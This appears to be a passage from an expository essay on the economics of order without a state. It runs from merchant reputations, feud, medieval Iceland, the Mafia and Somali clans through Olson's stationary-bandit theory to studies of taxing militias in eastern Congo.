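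Much of the dispute is now about how far the Maghribi traders relied on reputation and how far on law. Goldberg (2012), who reconstructed their business world, describes them as using both gossip and legal mechanisms. The letters support Greif's view that reputation mattered for overseas agents. The evidence that the traders formed a closed coalition is weaker, partly because the collection over-represents those who used one synagogue. In any case, the Maghribis lived under rulers who punished robbery, so their reputations had to deter fraud but not armed attack.

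Gossip works less well among strangers. Milgrom and colleagues modeled merchants who never meet the same partner twice and know nothing of each other's past. They added a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records but cannot force anyone to pay. Before a deal, each merchant may pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment, and if neither has one, they trade honestly. A victim of cheating may appeal, but only if he checked the records first. The judge then awards damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the refusal, and no one deals honestly with him again.

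Suppose an honest trade pays 1, cheating an honest partner pays 2, checking a partner's record and appealing to the judge each cost 0.5, and half of any damages is lost before reaching the victim. A judgment that costs the cheat 1 wipes out his gain and leaves the victim 0.5, just enough to cover the appeal. The cheat pays the judgment if his future trades, each worth 0.5 after the cost of checking, are worth at least 1 to him, which they are once w reaches two thirds. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, stresses that merchants need to know only whether a partner has unpaid judgments, not his whole history.

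The model fits the history less well. Milgrom and colleagues took their inspiration from the Champagne fairs, where merchants traded Flemish cloth and Italian spices in the 12th and 13th centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that the counts of Champagne ran public courts there and appointed wardens who by the 1260s could fine, imprison and confiscate goods. The legal scholar Emily Kadens calls the wider story of a medieval law merchant a myth. Boycotts did matter at Champagne, but the counts organised them, using them against people their officers could not reach. After Piacenzans robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza unless the victims got compensation.

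### When one side is much stronger

A boycott works only against someone who needs the victim's consent. Merchants can stop visiting a town that robs them, but a village cannot avoid an armed caravan that comes to raid it. Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007) studies such villages in west central Africa in the second half of the 19th century, using the reports of about 20 European travellers. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came from the coast to buy ivory, beeswax and rubber. They had guns, which they supplied to the interior but seldom sold to the villagers, and they could leave before anyone organised a pursuit.

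The villagers responded by keeping little worth stealing and trading on credit. Suppose a caravan earns 10 by staying at home, 30 by plundering a village with full stores, 20 by trading with it and 5 by plundering a village with almost nothing. The caravan will raid a village with full stores. If the stores are almost empty, it will stay at home, which leaves the village safe but without trade. Now suppose the caravan can advance cloth and tobacco in return for ivory worth 20 to it next season. It cannot steal ivory that nobody has collected, and it prefers lending to staying at home if it values next season's earnings more than half as much as this season's.

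A caravan that has lent to a village wants the villagers alive and able to work, so it has reason to keep other raiders away. The villagers repay because the caravan would otherwise return and seize what it could find. One trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief who had not paid.

Credit gave villages little protection if their wealth was livestock or slaves, which they could not leave in the forest until the buyer came. If plundering such a village yields 15, only caravans that give next season a weight above 0.75 will trade. A caravan with a weight of 0.9 values the loan at 18, which is 3 more than it would get by plundering, so the village can charge it up to 3 for permission to trade. These charges help to cover losses to less patient caravans. Leeson interprets the widespread demands for tribute as charges of this kind. He also notes that references to credit become common only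 after the Portuguese banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836, as ivory, rubber and wax replaced slaves.

That timing fits his explanation, but a growing export trade might have brought more credit anyway, and we cannot tell from travellers' reports how many villages caravans destroyed. The arrangement worked by keeping villagers from building up stocks, and it still left them exposed to any caravan that did not care about next season.

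### Feud

Where the parties are closer in strength, the threat of revenge can partly replace an enforcer. The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, had no chiefs with power to command when the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the 1930s. If a man killed another, the victim's relatives had a duty to kill the killer or one of his close kin. A mediator could shelter the killer and propose compensation, usually 40 or more cattle, but could not impose it.

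Collective liability gives a man's relatives a reason to stop him from killing, though it seems unjust because it may fall on a cousin who did nothing. Deterrence also requires less information, because the victim's family needs to know only the attacker's kin group, which is often easier to find out than his identity. Because the group outlives its members, an old man who expects few future dealings himself still has to consider how his actions will affect his sons. The anthropologist Max Gluckman added that marriages between groups give many people relatives on both sides of a feud, and these people press for a settlement.

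Feuds fail to keep order when the two sides disagree about whether the score is even, so that each killing looks like justice to one family and a new crime to the other. A large family also has little to fear from a small one. And revenge deters less when there is more to steal. *Organizing Violence* (Bates, Greif and Singh, 2001) models this last problem with two groups that divide their time between work, military training and leisure. Each group sees how the other has divided its time and then decides whether to raid.

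Suppose raiders can capture a fifth of a neighbour's herd but lose the equivalent of ten cattle through deaths and later revenge. A herd of 40 is safe because a raid would take only eight cattle, but a herd of 80 attracts raiders because they would take 16. Its owners can keep the herd below 50, in which case, as Bates and colleagues put it, "poverty can be the price of peace". Or the owners can move people from herding to train as fighters, until a raid would capture only a tenth of the herd. The group then grows richer but has to stay armed.

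They illustrate this with 13th-century England, where a boom in wool made land more valuable and magnates spent their gains on armed followers. Their other case is the Kikuyu of central Kenya, whose land rose in value in the 20th century because of coffee and the growth of Nairobi. Families first fought over land in court. Killings followed during the Mau Mau rebellion of the 1950s, which killed 32 white colonists and more than 2,000 Kikuyu. Both countries had governments, so the cases show that rising wealth can increase violence where protection is largely private, but they are weaker evidence about societies with no state. Bates and colleagues' solution is a specialist in violence who is paid to protect property.

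### Protection for sale

In medieval Iceland, people could trade the right to enforce a judgment. Norse settlers founded a national assembly there in 930. The country had courts and agreed laws but no king, army or police. Its leading men held about three dozen chieftaincies, which they could inherit, buy or share. Every farmer had to follow a chieftain but could choose which one and leave him for another.

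In a 1979 article, the economist David Friedman explained how Iceland's private enforcement of law could protect the weak. Suppose a poor farmer wins a fine of 100 from a thief who has more fighting men and will not pay. The farmer can sell his claim for 60 to someone strong enough to collect it, who then earns 40. Thieves therefore have less reason to pick on people who cannot fight. Someone who lost a case and still refused to pay became an outlaw, whom anyone could kill without penalty.

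The system lasted about three centuries. By the early 13th century, half a dozen families had acquired most of the chieftaincies, so a farmer could no longer threaten to leave for a rival. The families fought one another for some 40 years, until in 1262–64 the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler. One explanation is that a church tithe, introduced in the 1090s, gave chieftains who owned churches an income that did not depend on keeping their followers content. The Norwegian king also backed some families against others.

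Friedman estimated that even during these wars the killing rate was about the same as the murder rate in the United States when he wrote. Icelanders nevertheless thought the violence bad enough to pay taxes to a foreign king in return for peace. Distance had also protected them from invasion, so their chieftains never had to defend the country against a state.

The Sicilian Mafia sold protection in a country whose state many people distrusted or could not use. The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that private protection was the Mafia's main business, and that mafiosi differed from ordinary criminals because they guaranteed other people's deals. A cattle breeder told him that buyer and seller each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a third man a percentage to see the sale through. Mafiosi also enforced price-fixing agreements among businesses that could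 not easily take disputes over them to court.

Gambetta did not think this made them benign. A protector gains if honest dealing remains difficult without him, and he has no interest in protecting people who do not pay. Customers can seldom switch protectors, because the man who offers protection in a district usually keeps competitors out. Some people pay because they want the service and others pay so that their property won't be burned down, and often the same person pays for both reasons.

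California's prisons show how a community can outgrow reputation as a way of keeping order. Prisoners deal in drugs and lend money, but cannot complain to the guards if someone does not pay. The political economist David Skarbek, in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), explains that until the 1950s an informal "convict code" kept order, because prisons held few people and an inmate's reputation followed him. The state's prison population grew from under 10,000 in the 1940s to over 170,000 in 2006, and prisoners increasingly lived among strangers.

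Gangs replaced the code. Each gang answers for its members, so a lender who doesn't know a borrower needs to know only his gang. That gang will make the borrower pay, or punish him itself, to avoid a war with the lender's gang. As in a feud, collective responsibility makes up for not knowing the individual, but a gang chooses and disciplines its members.

The gangs can also govern outside prison. The Mexican Mafia taxes street drug dealers in southern California, who pay because they expect to go to prison one day, where the gang could harm them. Skarbek supports his explanation by noting that smaller prison communities, including California's women's prisons, have kept order without such gangs. His explanation may be incomplete, since more street-gang members and racial conflict also entered the prisons in the same decades.

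### Somalia without a government

Somalia lost its central government in 1991, when rebels drove out the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre, and had no effective replacement for many years. In much of the country, clan elders settled disputes under customary law, in which a group of male relatives jointly pays compensation for a member's offence. In the 2007 article *Better Off Stateless*, Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare from just before the collapse with figures for 2000 to 2005. Fourteen had improved, including life expectancy and infant mortality, while school enrolment and adult literacy had fallen.

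The comparison makes statelessness look better in two ways. Barre's government had bombed its own cities, so it set a low standard. The dates also leave out the early 1990s, when war and famine killed hundreds of thousands of people. Benjamin Powell, Ryan Ford and Alex Nowrasteh answered part of this objection in 2008 by comparing Somalia with other African countries, and found that it had gained on them in several respects. But aid and money from Somalis abroad paid for part of the improvement. The evidence supports only the claim that, for some years, many Somalis were no worse off without a government than they had been under Barre's.

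Protection in Somalia also became less divided. The political scientist Ken Menkhaus writes that business owners in Mogadishu stopped paying militia leaders in 1999 and hired the gunmen away to serve local Islamic courts. The courts later joined forces and in 2006 drove the warlords out of the capital, which they governed for about six months until Ethiopia invaded.

### Would one protector win?

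Friedman had made the general case for private protection in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), where he imagined people buying it from competing firms, much as they buy insurance. Suppose a customer of one firm accuses a customer of another of stealing a television. The firms could fight, but they would have to pay guards more to risk their lives, and customers would leave for a firm with lower prices. The firms would do better to agree in advance on an arbitrator whose decisions both accept. Because they would expect many more disputes with each other, neither would want a reputation for ignoring rulings it disliked. Friedman thought that states fight more readily because their rulers can pass the costs on to taxpayers, who cannot easily switch governments.

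The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the protection firms in one area would become a single dominant agency. If one firm usually won its fights, the loser's customers would move to the winner. If each won close to its own headquarters, they would end up with separate territories. If they were evenly matched and tired of fighting, they would accept a common judge, whose system would then stand over both. Nozick argued that protection differs from most goods because its value depends on how strong other people's protectors are, so even the second-best protector may be useless against customers of the best one.

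Nozick then argued that the dominant agency could rightly stop outsiders from using unreliable methods of justice against its customers if it compensated those outsiders by protecting them too. It would then be a minimal state that had arisen without anyone planning it or violating anyone's rights. Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, objected that no actual state had arisen this way. His objection is relevant to whether Nozick justified the state, but much less to whether one agency would win.

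Friedman replied that whether the prediction holds depends on economies of scale. If the best size for a protection firm is large, two or three firms will serve a whole country and can conspire to rule it. If there are 10,000 firms, customers of any group that began to behave like a government would switch to the others.

Tyler Cowen raised a harder objection in 1992. He argued that firms must cooperate to settle disputes, and that a network able to shut out members who ignore arbitration can also shut out newcomers and fix prices. Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham replied in 2003 that once other firms use arbitration, each firm wants to use it too, because the alternative is a costly fight, whereas each firm in a price-fixing agreement gains by undercutting the rest. Their reply is persuasive about a firm that wants to lower its prices, but less so about a newcomer if the established firms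 can attack it.

The historical cases favour Nozick more than Friedman. Iceland's chieftaincies fell into a few hands, mafia families hold territories, and Mogadishu's courts merged. But this concentration of power took almost three centuries in Iceland, so rivalry among protectors can be stable for a long time if none of them can easily turn a small lead into a large one.

### What each case relied on

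| Case | Numbers | Repeated dealings | Exit | Rough equality of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shasta ranchers | A few neighbours | For decades | Costly | Yes, with police in reserve |
| Maghribi traders | Hundreds, linked by letters | Frequent within the group | Merchants could hire other agents | Less important, because rulers punished robbery |
| African villages | Several caravans, many villages | Credit encouraged them | Caravans could stay away, villagers could not | No |
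| Feuding kin groups | Few groups in each area | Constant | Difficult | Essential |
| Iceland | About 36 chieftaincies, later some six families | Constant | Farmers could change chieftain | Among chieftains, until about 1200 |
| Mafia and prison gangs | Few protectors | Constant | Very limited | Between gangs, not between gang and customer |
| Somalia | Several large clans, many smaller groups | Constant within a district | Herders could move | Between some clans |

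Groups can grow larger without a ruler if letters, records or collective responsibility provide enough information. Weaker people can protect themselves if they are able to leave. Icelandic farmers, for example, could move their support to another chieftain. Only the African villages kept order without either this option or rough equality, and they did it by owning little. In the 13th century, a few Icelandic chieftains won control of whole districts and began to collect regular dues from the farmers there, including those who had never chosen to follow them.

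## Why a bandit would settle down and govern

Farmers may be better off paying regular dues to a ruler they never chose than suffering occasional raids. Olson came to this idea by chance while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. The warlords had conquered territory with armed bands, made themselves its lords, taxed it heavily and kept much of the money. Feng stood out for using his army against bandits, and he defeated the sizeable army of a roving bandit, White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This seemed odd, because he had no better claim to their goods than a bandit had, and he took a share every year, whereas a bandit robbed people and left.

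Olson's explanation begins with a roving bandit, who takes everything he can carry before moving on, because whatever he leaves will go to the next band. Farmers learn to plant only what they can hide, so the next band finds very little.

The leader of a roving band can gain more by staying in one place. He becomes a "stationary bandit", who drives out other thieves and announces that he will take a fixed share of each harvest. Because farmers keep the rest, they have a reason to plant again and to save for oxen that will make later harvests larger. He has a reason to stop his men from killing or maiming farmers, since that would shrink the harvests he taxes. He will also pay for a dam or a court if his share of the extra harvest covers the cost. Olson called this "the first blessing of the invisible hand", after Adam Smith's image of self-interest that serves others by accident. The sociologist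 Charles Tilly had already compared states to protection rackets, but Olson put more weight on what the victims gain.

### How much he takes

Suppose a valley would produce 100 units of grain without taxes, and a tax rate of t reduces output to 100(1−t) because farmers work less when they keep less of each extra unit. The ruler collects 100t(1−t), and the farmers keep the rest.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for the farmers |
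|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue peaks at 25, when the tax rate is one half and output is 50. A selfish ruler stops at that rate because a higher one would bring him less. The rate at which revenue peaks depends on how strongly people respond to taxes, and in one of Olson's examples it is one third.

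The ruler also has to be the only one taking from the farmers. Suppose two bandits share the valley, and each chooses his share of the harvest while taking the other's as given. Each does best by demanding a third. Output falls to 33, the bandits get 11 each, and the farmers keep 11. With five bandits, each demands a sixth, they collect about 14 in total, and the farmers keep less than 3. A bandit who demands a little more bears only part of the resulting loss, and the others bear the rest. A single ruler bears the whole loss in revenue, so he demands less than rivals would together, and both he and the farmers end up with more.

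### What he spends it on

A ruler who takes half of any gain in output will pay for a dam only if it raises output by at least twice its cost. A dam that costs 10 and adds 30 to the harvest brings him 15, so he builds it. A dam that costs 10 and adds 15 would also leave the valley richer, but it would bring him only 7.5, so he doesn't build it. Under what Olson called the reciprocal rule, a ruler who receives a share S of any increase in output spends on public goods, such as dams, courts and policing, until the last unit of spending raises output by 1/S.

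Olson and the economist Martin McGuire worked out the mathematics in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, gives a numerical example in which spending G on public goods would allow an untaxed economy to produce 64√G. Taxes reduce this output in the same proportion as in the valley. An autocrat sets the tax at 50 per cent and spends 64 on public goods. Output is 256. He collects 128 and keeps 64 of it, and his subjects keep 128. A community that taxed itself only to pay for public goods would set the rate at 25 per cent, spend 144 and keep 432.

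The autocrat's subjects would be better off governing themselves, but they are much better off under him than with no government, because in this example output is zero without any public goods.

Dishonest officials can undo part of the gain, for the same reason a second bandit can. In McGuire's example, if tax collectors add a bribe equal to the official tax, the autocrat cuts his tax rate to 25 per cent and his spending on public goods to 16, and his subjects' income falls by half.

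### Rulers who also earn a living

An encompassing interest is a stake in a society's total output large enough that its holder gains from protecting and raising that output. An autocrat's stake is his tax share. A ruling majority has a larger stake because its members also work and trade, so they lose income of their own when taxes discourage production.

Suppose the ruling group earns a share F of all market income. It pays the same tax rate as everyone else and shares out the proceeds among its members. Its income is then

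100(1−t) × [F + (1−F)t]

and the rate that makes this largest is

t = (1−2F) / (2(1−F))

If F is zero, the group is an autocrat and its best tax rate is one half. If F is a quarter, the best rate is one third. The group then has an income of 33, compared with 31 if it had copied the autocrat and 25 if it had taxed nobody. Everyone else has 33, compared with 19 under the autocrat's rate. If F is one half, the best rate is zero, because the group would lose as much from lower production as it gained by taxing the other half of the population.

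McGuire and Olson called a group "super-encompassing" if its stake is large enough that it redistributes nothing to itself and treats people who have no power as well as it treats its own members. Taxes for public goods lower the stake required, because they already discourage production before the group takes anything for itself. In McGuire's example, a stake of one third is enough.

| Ruling group's share of market income | Tax rate | Spent on public goods | Output | Redistributed to the rulers |
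|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (an autocrat) | 50% | 64 | 256 | 64 |
| One quarter | 33% | 114 | 455 | 38 |
| One third or more | 25% | 144 | 576 | 0 |

F is a share of income, not of population. In this model, landowners who make up a tenth of the population but earn half its income would redistribute nothing. A poor majority that earned a quarter of the income would tax at one third.

Real democracies do not tax less than autocracies, however. Dourado's *An Olsonian puzzle* compared 162 countries and estimated that a fully democratic government in a country of average wealth would spend about 37.5 per cent of national income, against 24.5 per cent for a fully autocratic one. Tax burdens showed the same pattern. In the 18th century, parliamentary Britain collected a larger share of its people's income than the Bourbon kings of France did, although Olson believed the kings had collected all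 they could.

Part of the difference may be that voters want pensions and health care, which the model leaves out. Autocrats can also collect in ways that tax statistics miss, such as taking the profits of a state oil company. Olson warned that democracies need not redistribute less than dictatorships, since narrow groups often decide particular policies. A lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of national income bears only about 1 per cent of the losses it causes, so it gains from pressing for favours until each dollar it wins costs the country a hundred. Even so, Dourado's figures give little support to the simple prediction that majorities tax less.

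### How long he expects to rule

All this assumes that the bandit expects to stay. Suppose a ruler could seize a mill and sell it for 100, or leave it alone and collect 8 a year in tax. The tax takes 12.5 years to add up to 100, so he gains by seizing the mill if he expects to rule for less time than that. This treats later money as worth the same as money today. If he discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, he needs to expect about 20 years in power before he leaves the mill alone. At 8 per cent, he will seize it however long he expects to rule.

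Seizing one mill also discourages people from building others. But most of the resulting loss comes in later years, so a ruler who does not expect to be in power then will ignore it. He will also gain by refusing to repay his debts and by printing money that will cause inflation after he has spent it. In the extreme case, he behaves like a roving bandit even though he stays in one place. Economists have since tested how armed groups in eastern Congo respond to such incentives.

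War can shorten a ruler's time horizon even if he is sure of surviving, because he may not know which territory he will still hold. Olson therefore thought settled rule was most advantageous where a territory had natural frontiers. He noted that the earliest states arose mostly on farmland surrounded by deserts, mountains or sea, barriers that also made it harder for defeated people to leave.

A patient ruler would like to promise that he will never seize anything, since people would then invest more and he could tax the results. But no judge can overrule an autocrat, so nobody can hold him to the promise. Suppose draining a field costs 50 and brings its owner 8 a year after tax. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the ruler will take the field, the owner can expect about ten years of income, worth 80, and drains it. If the chance is one in five, the owner can expect only 40 and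 does not drain it, so the crop is lost even if the ruler never takes a field.

This fear is reasonable even under a good ruler, because the next one may be worse. A country could reduce the uncertainty by giving an independent body the power to choose the next ruler. But a body strong enough to install a new ruler against opposition could also remove the current one, so an autocrat will not allow it. Olson argued that this makes dictatorships especially prone to succession crises.

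Hereditary monarchy is a partial remedy. The king's son is very unlikely to be the most talented person for the job, but everyone knows who comes next, and a king who cares about his son has a reason to look beyond his own death. A 70-year-old ruler who expects to live ten more years would seize the mill if he considered only his own income, but would leave it alone if he also counted his heir's. Olson noted that subjects have good reason to want their king to live long.

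Olson concluded that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers had ever respected property and contracts, and that growth under dictatorship lasts for only one or two rulers. China is partial evidence against the second claim, since it grew fast under several leaders after 1978 without independent courts. For much of that time, though, the Communist Party's rules and customs limited how long its leaders stayed, so successions were more predictable than most.

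Elected leaders usually have shorter terms than dictators and may be just as selfish, but Olson argued that property is still safe in a secure democracy because it depends on laws and courts that remain in place when a leader goes. He noted that people in such countries set up trusts for their great-grandchildren.

### Rulers with other aims

Tyler Cowen objects, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, that Olson's bandit maximises profit like a firm, whereas Stalin and Mao may have been maximising their personal power or something stranger. Olson had a partial answer. He thought that most of what autocrats cost their subjects comes from their appetite for armies, prestige and territory, and little of it from palaces. A ruler who wants to conquer his neighbours needs revenue as much as one who wants to live in luxury, so he too has reason to keep his farmers working. But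 this does not explain policies that destroy the tax base, such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of the people whose work was supposed to fund his ambitions.

Olson argued that Stalin had found a way to take more than the peak of the revenue curve allows. According to Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is Now Online*, Stalin nationalised land and nearly all capital and kept basic wages low, but took fairly little from extra earnings. People worked hard partly because they were too poor to afford leisure and partly because they kept most of their pay for extra work.

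Suppose the valley's ruler drops his 50 per cent tax and instead demands 75 units a year, whatever the harvest. The farmers keep everything above 75, so they have as much reason to work as if they were untaxed. They grow 100 and keep 25, the same amount they kept under the old tax, but the ruler now gets 75 instead of 25.

McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, analysed a ruler who can charge people fixed sums in this way. The ruler raises the charge until his subjects have the lowest standard of living they will tolerate without removing him. He may even spend more on public goods than a perfect democracy would, because poorer people work more and their extra work makes roads and schools more productive. The ordinary stationary bandit therefore leaves his subjects something mainly because taking more would discourage them from working. A ruler with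 better ways of measuring and charging them could leave them with less. Olson thought Stalin's system could not last because it depended unusually heavily on its managers, and he believed this dependence eventually destroyed it.

McGuire and Olson also assume that a ruler stays in power without effort, but growth can strengthen the people who want to replace him. Robinson's *When is a State Predatory?* (2001) models this danger. If a ruler collects 25 a year and has a 5 per cent chance of losing power each year, he can expect about 20 years in office and 500 in total. A new road would add 10 a year to his revenue after its cost is covered, but it would also help his opponents to organise, raising his risk of losing power to 6 per cent. He could then expect 35 a year for almost 17 years, or 583 in total, so he builds the road.

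Suppose the same ruler also has an oil field that brings in another 100 a year and does not need the road. He can expect 2,500 in total without the road and 2,250 with it, so he does not build it. A ruler who cared only about this year would have built it for the extra 10. In Robinson's model, a larger stake and a longer view can both make policy worse, the reverse of what Olson expected. If roads last for many years, patience also has the effect Olson described, and either effect may be stronger. The opponents could offer to compensate the ruler after taking over, but he has no reason to believe them, and this commitment problem prevents the bargain.

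Robinson's examples are hard to reconcile with the simple version of Olson's theory. The Somoza family ruled Nicaragua from 1937 to 1979 and came to own about a third of its economy, yet income per head grew more slowly there than anywhere else in Latin America. Ferdinand Marcos acquired controlling interests in Philippine mines, banks, hotels and shipping lines. Between 1965 and 1986, Philippine income per head fell from slightly above South Korea's to a third of it. South Korea's dictators held no comparable private stake. In Zaire, President Mobutu let a road network of about 90,000 miles shrink to about 6,000, which Robinson attributes to Mobutu's fear that roads would help people organise against him. The same fear made Tsar Nicholas I and the Austrian chancellor Metternich slow to build railways. In 1850 Russia had about 500 kilometres of track, while Britain had nearly 9,800.

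These cases are evidence against the idea that rulers with larger private fortunes govern better. But the Somozas and Marcos got their businesses largely by seizing or extorting them, and this alone would have frightened off other investors, whether or not the rulers wanted to build roads. The evidence against the time-horizon argument is weaker, because nobody can observe how long a dictator expected to stay in power. Robinson admits that dynasties that ruled for decades may have feared overthrow all along and been lucky, although he thinks the Somozas felt secure for most of their rule.

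### Subjects who can be singled out or replaced

A ruling majority in Olson's model limits how much it takes because it pays the same tax rate as everyone else. *Failures in Governance* drops this assumption. Suppose the majority earns 60 of the valley's 100 units and the minority earns 40. Under a single rate the majority would redistribute nothing. If it can recognise the minority by language or religion and tax them separately, it will set their rate at 50 per cent. The minority's output falls to 20, of which they keep 10. The majority's income rises to 70, although the valley produces only 80. McGuire calls such a minority an internal colony, because the majority treats it exactly as an autocrat would and pays for the minority's roads and courts only when the tax these generate covers their cost.

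Letting the minority elect its own local government may not help. Azfar and McGuire found in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* that a democratic local government under an autocratic centre would choose to do nothing. The centre has already pushed taxes so high that another unit of tax costs the region about two units of output, while another unit of public goods would add about two. If the local government raised a unit of tax and spent it on public goods, output would stay the same and its people would be one unit poorer. The result assumes that the two governments provide the same kinds of public goods, so a local government might still help if it knew about needs the centre could not meet.

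A ruler's interest in protecting people also depends on whether they are the best source of revenue. Many landlords in the Scottish Highlands once valued their tenants as fighting men, but in the late 18th and 19th centuries they evicted thousands of families to make room for sheep, which brought in higher rents. Suppose a glen yields 100 a year from its tenants and 300 from a sheep farmer, and clearing it has a one-time cost of 1,000. A landlord who expects to hold the glen for only two years leaves the tenants alone, while one who expects to pass it on to his grandchildren clears it.

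The landlords did not have a monopoly on violence and relied on the British state to enforce the evictions. But a sovereign would make the same calculation. Olson's bandit has an encompassing interest in what his territory produces, and he protects the inhabitants only because they produce it. Olson did not discuss what happens when something else can do their work more cheaply, such as sheep or, as later writers have asked, AI.

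## Evidence from armed groups that tax

Olson's theory is hard to test on the rulers it describes, because they kept no statistics until they had formed governments. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo can be studied instead. The state lost control of much of the region in the 1990s, and since then these groups have driven out rivals, collected taxes and judged disputes, recently enough for people to remember it.

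*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018) uses villagers' memories to reconstruct what armed groups did each year from 1995 to 2013 in 239 villages and 411 mines linked to them. Surveyors spent a week in each village. They trained local people who knew its history, interviewed six to eight households in private, and then held a day-long meeting to settle differences between the accounts. Villagers remember who ruled them better than they remember what a kilogram of ore cost, so the study's main results use American prices.

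### Coltan at the roadblock, gold in the pocket

The test used two sudden price rises, one in coltan and one in gold. Coltan is a bulky ore used in electronics. In 2000, after Sony announced that its PlayStation 2 games console would go on sale for Christmas, processing firms rushed to buy coltan, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe place for their money, and by 2012 it was up to six times as high as before. Buyers abroad drove both rises, so the armed groups are very unlikely to have caused them.

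Coltan is harder to hide than gold. Porters carry coltan from the mine on foot, in bags of up to 75 kilograms, and an armed group with a roadblock can inspect every bag. A gold miner finds at most about ten grams a day, which he can hide or even swallow. Suppose a miner digs up 100 dollars' worth of either mineral in a month, and the group demands a fifth. It gets 20 dollars from the coltan miner but only 2 from a gold miner who shows it a tenth of what he found. It would do better to charge the gold miner 10 dollars for a permit to work, because he cannot hide himself. It can also tax what his family buys in their village, which is on average ten hours' walk from the mine.

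Armed groups behaved much like this. When the price of coltan rose, they settled at coltan mines, guarded them and taxed the loads coming out, mostly at mines near the airstrips from which traders flew the ore abroad. When the price of gold rose, they sold work permits at the mines but settled in the villages, where they taxed food markets and set up offices to collect the money. Doubling the price of coltan raised a combined score for taxing, guarding and monopolising force at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical place is from the average. Doubling the price of gold raised a similar score in gold villages by 0.33 standard deviations. Both effects are moderate. Groups also closed their tax offices and courts in coltan villages during the boom, apparently because roadblocks earned more for less work.

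The boom also brought fighting. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with a rise of 25 points in gold areas. A richer mine gives an armed group more reason to settle, but it also attracts rivals who may drive the group out. The price rises are therefore useful for studying where groups settle, but they cannot isolate the effect of expecting to stay.

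### The NDC-R

By September 2017 the militia Nduma Defence of Congo-Renovated (NDC-R) controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It had 2,377 fighters and administrators, about one for every 16 taxpayers, and its weapons included 1,180 spears and 2,028 AK-47 rifles. Its officials took a census of each village and collected a monthly poll tax, using tokens much as the Belgian colonial government had. They also sold mining permits, took a weekly share of the crops to feed the troops, and ran monopolies on beer, spirits and cigarettes. Businesses paid a 10 per cent tax on turnover, a rate the group chose in order to compete with the Congolese state.

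The NDC-R punished theft, sexual offences, spying and tax evasion under its own legal system, and it had a logo and an anthem. It met much of Weber's definition of a state, although another state claimed the same territory. Some of the evidence on such groups comes from their own officers and documents, which may make their rule look more orderly than villagers found it.

### Who gained

Olson expected people to be better off under a settled bandit than under roving ones. Sánchez de la Sierra tested this with an index that combined cattle purchases, the number of people moving into a village, and weddings, which are costly because the groom's side pays a bride price. Settled local or regional militias raised the index by 0.24 standard deviations, and national army units that taxed illegally for their own profit raised it by 0.32. Groups tied to foreign interests brought no measurable gain.

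Bandits may choose villages that are about to prosper. To account for this, a second estimate used a peace deal that led many groups to leave their villages by 2005, for reasons largely unrelated to any particular village. In this estimate, a militia raised the index by 0.71, and the main foreign-backed group again made no clear difference. The deal may have affected villages in other ways, so the larger figure is not necessarily more accurate.

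Sánchez de la Sierra argues that the gains arose because militias and soldiers care more about the population than outsiders do. But the gain under militias came mostly from regional militias, which households regarded as legitimate in only 20 per cent of cases. Village militias, regarded as legitimate in 75 per cent of cases, were weaker and produced no clear gain. The ability to keep other armed men out may therefore matter as much as goodwill.

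More recent reports fit the finding about foreign-backed groups. M23, a rebel movement supported by Rwanda, runs its own administration in parts of eastern Congo and pays its fighters from taxes and minerals, according to allAfrica's *How Rwanda-Backed M23 Rebels Finance Their War in DR Congo* (2026). A shop owner in Goma said in the report that the economy was worse than before M23 came. Amnesty International, in allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026), accuses the movement of abusing the miners whose output it takes. The war has also closed Goma's airport and banks, so M23's taxes are not the only cause of the decline.

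### What happened when a group could no longer tax

A military operation in 2009 provided a more direct test of how much a bandit's time horizon matters. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025) uses the same village histories to study the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu rebel group that settled in the chiefdom of Basile in 2005. Its fighters ran courts and charged the average household about $65 a year through poll taxes, road tolls and market fees. Armed groups attacked its villages about half as often as they attacked other villages. Some village chiefs had asked the FDLR for protection, and it had sent five or six fighters to each village.

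In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched Kimia II, an operation against the FDLR, as a concession to Rwanda in a conflict centred on another province. About 30,000 soldiers faced at most 4,000 fighters, who left their villages in Basile without a fight and regrouped in the forest nearby. The army had too few men in the villages to protect the residents. The FDLR could no longer tax the villagers but could still raid them, and Olson's theory predicts plunder in that situation.

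The researchers compared the change in these villages with the change in villages the FDLR had not held. Kimia II raised the yearly chance of an FDLR attack by 24 percentage points, from about 7 per cent. The violence that came with the raids also rose.

| Yearly chance that a village suffered | Before Kimia II | After Kimia II |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping | 6% | 30% |
| Plunder | 8% | 26% |
| Rape | 4% | 14% |

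The increase lasted four to five years. It ended when the army took firmer control of the area and the fighters moved away.

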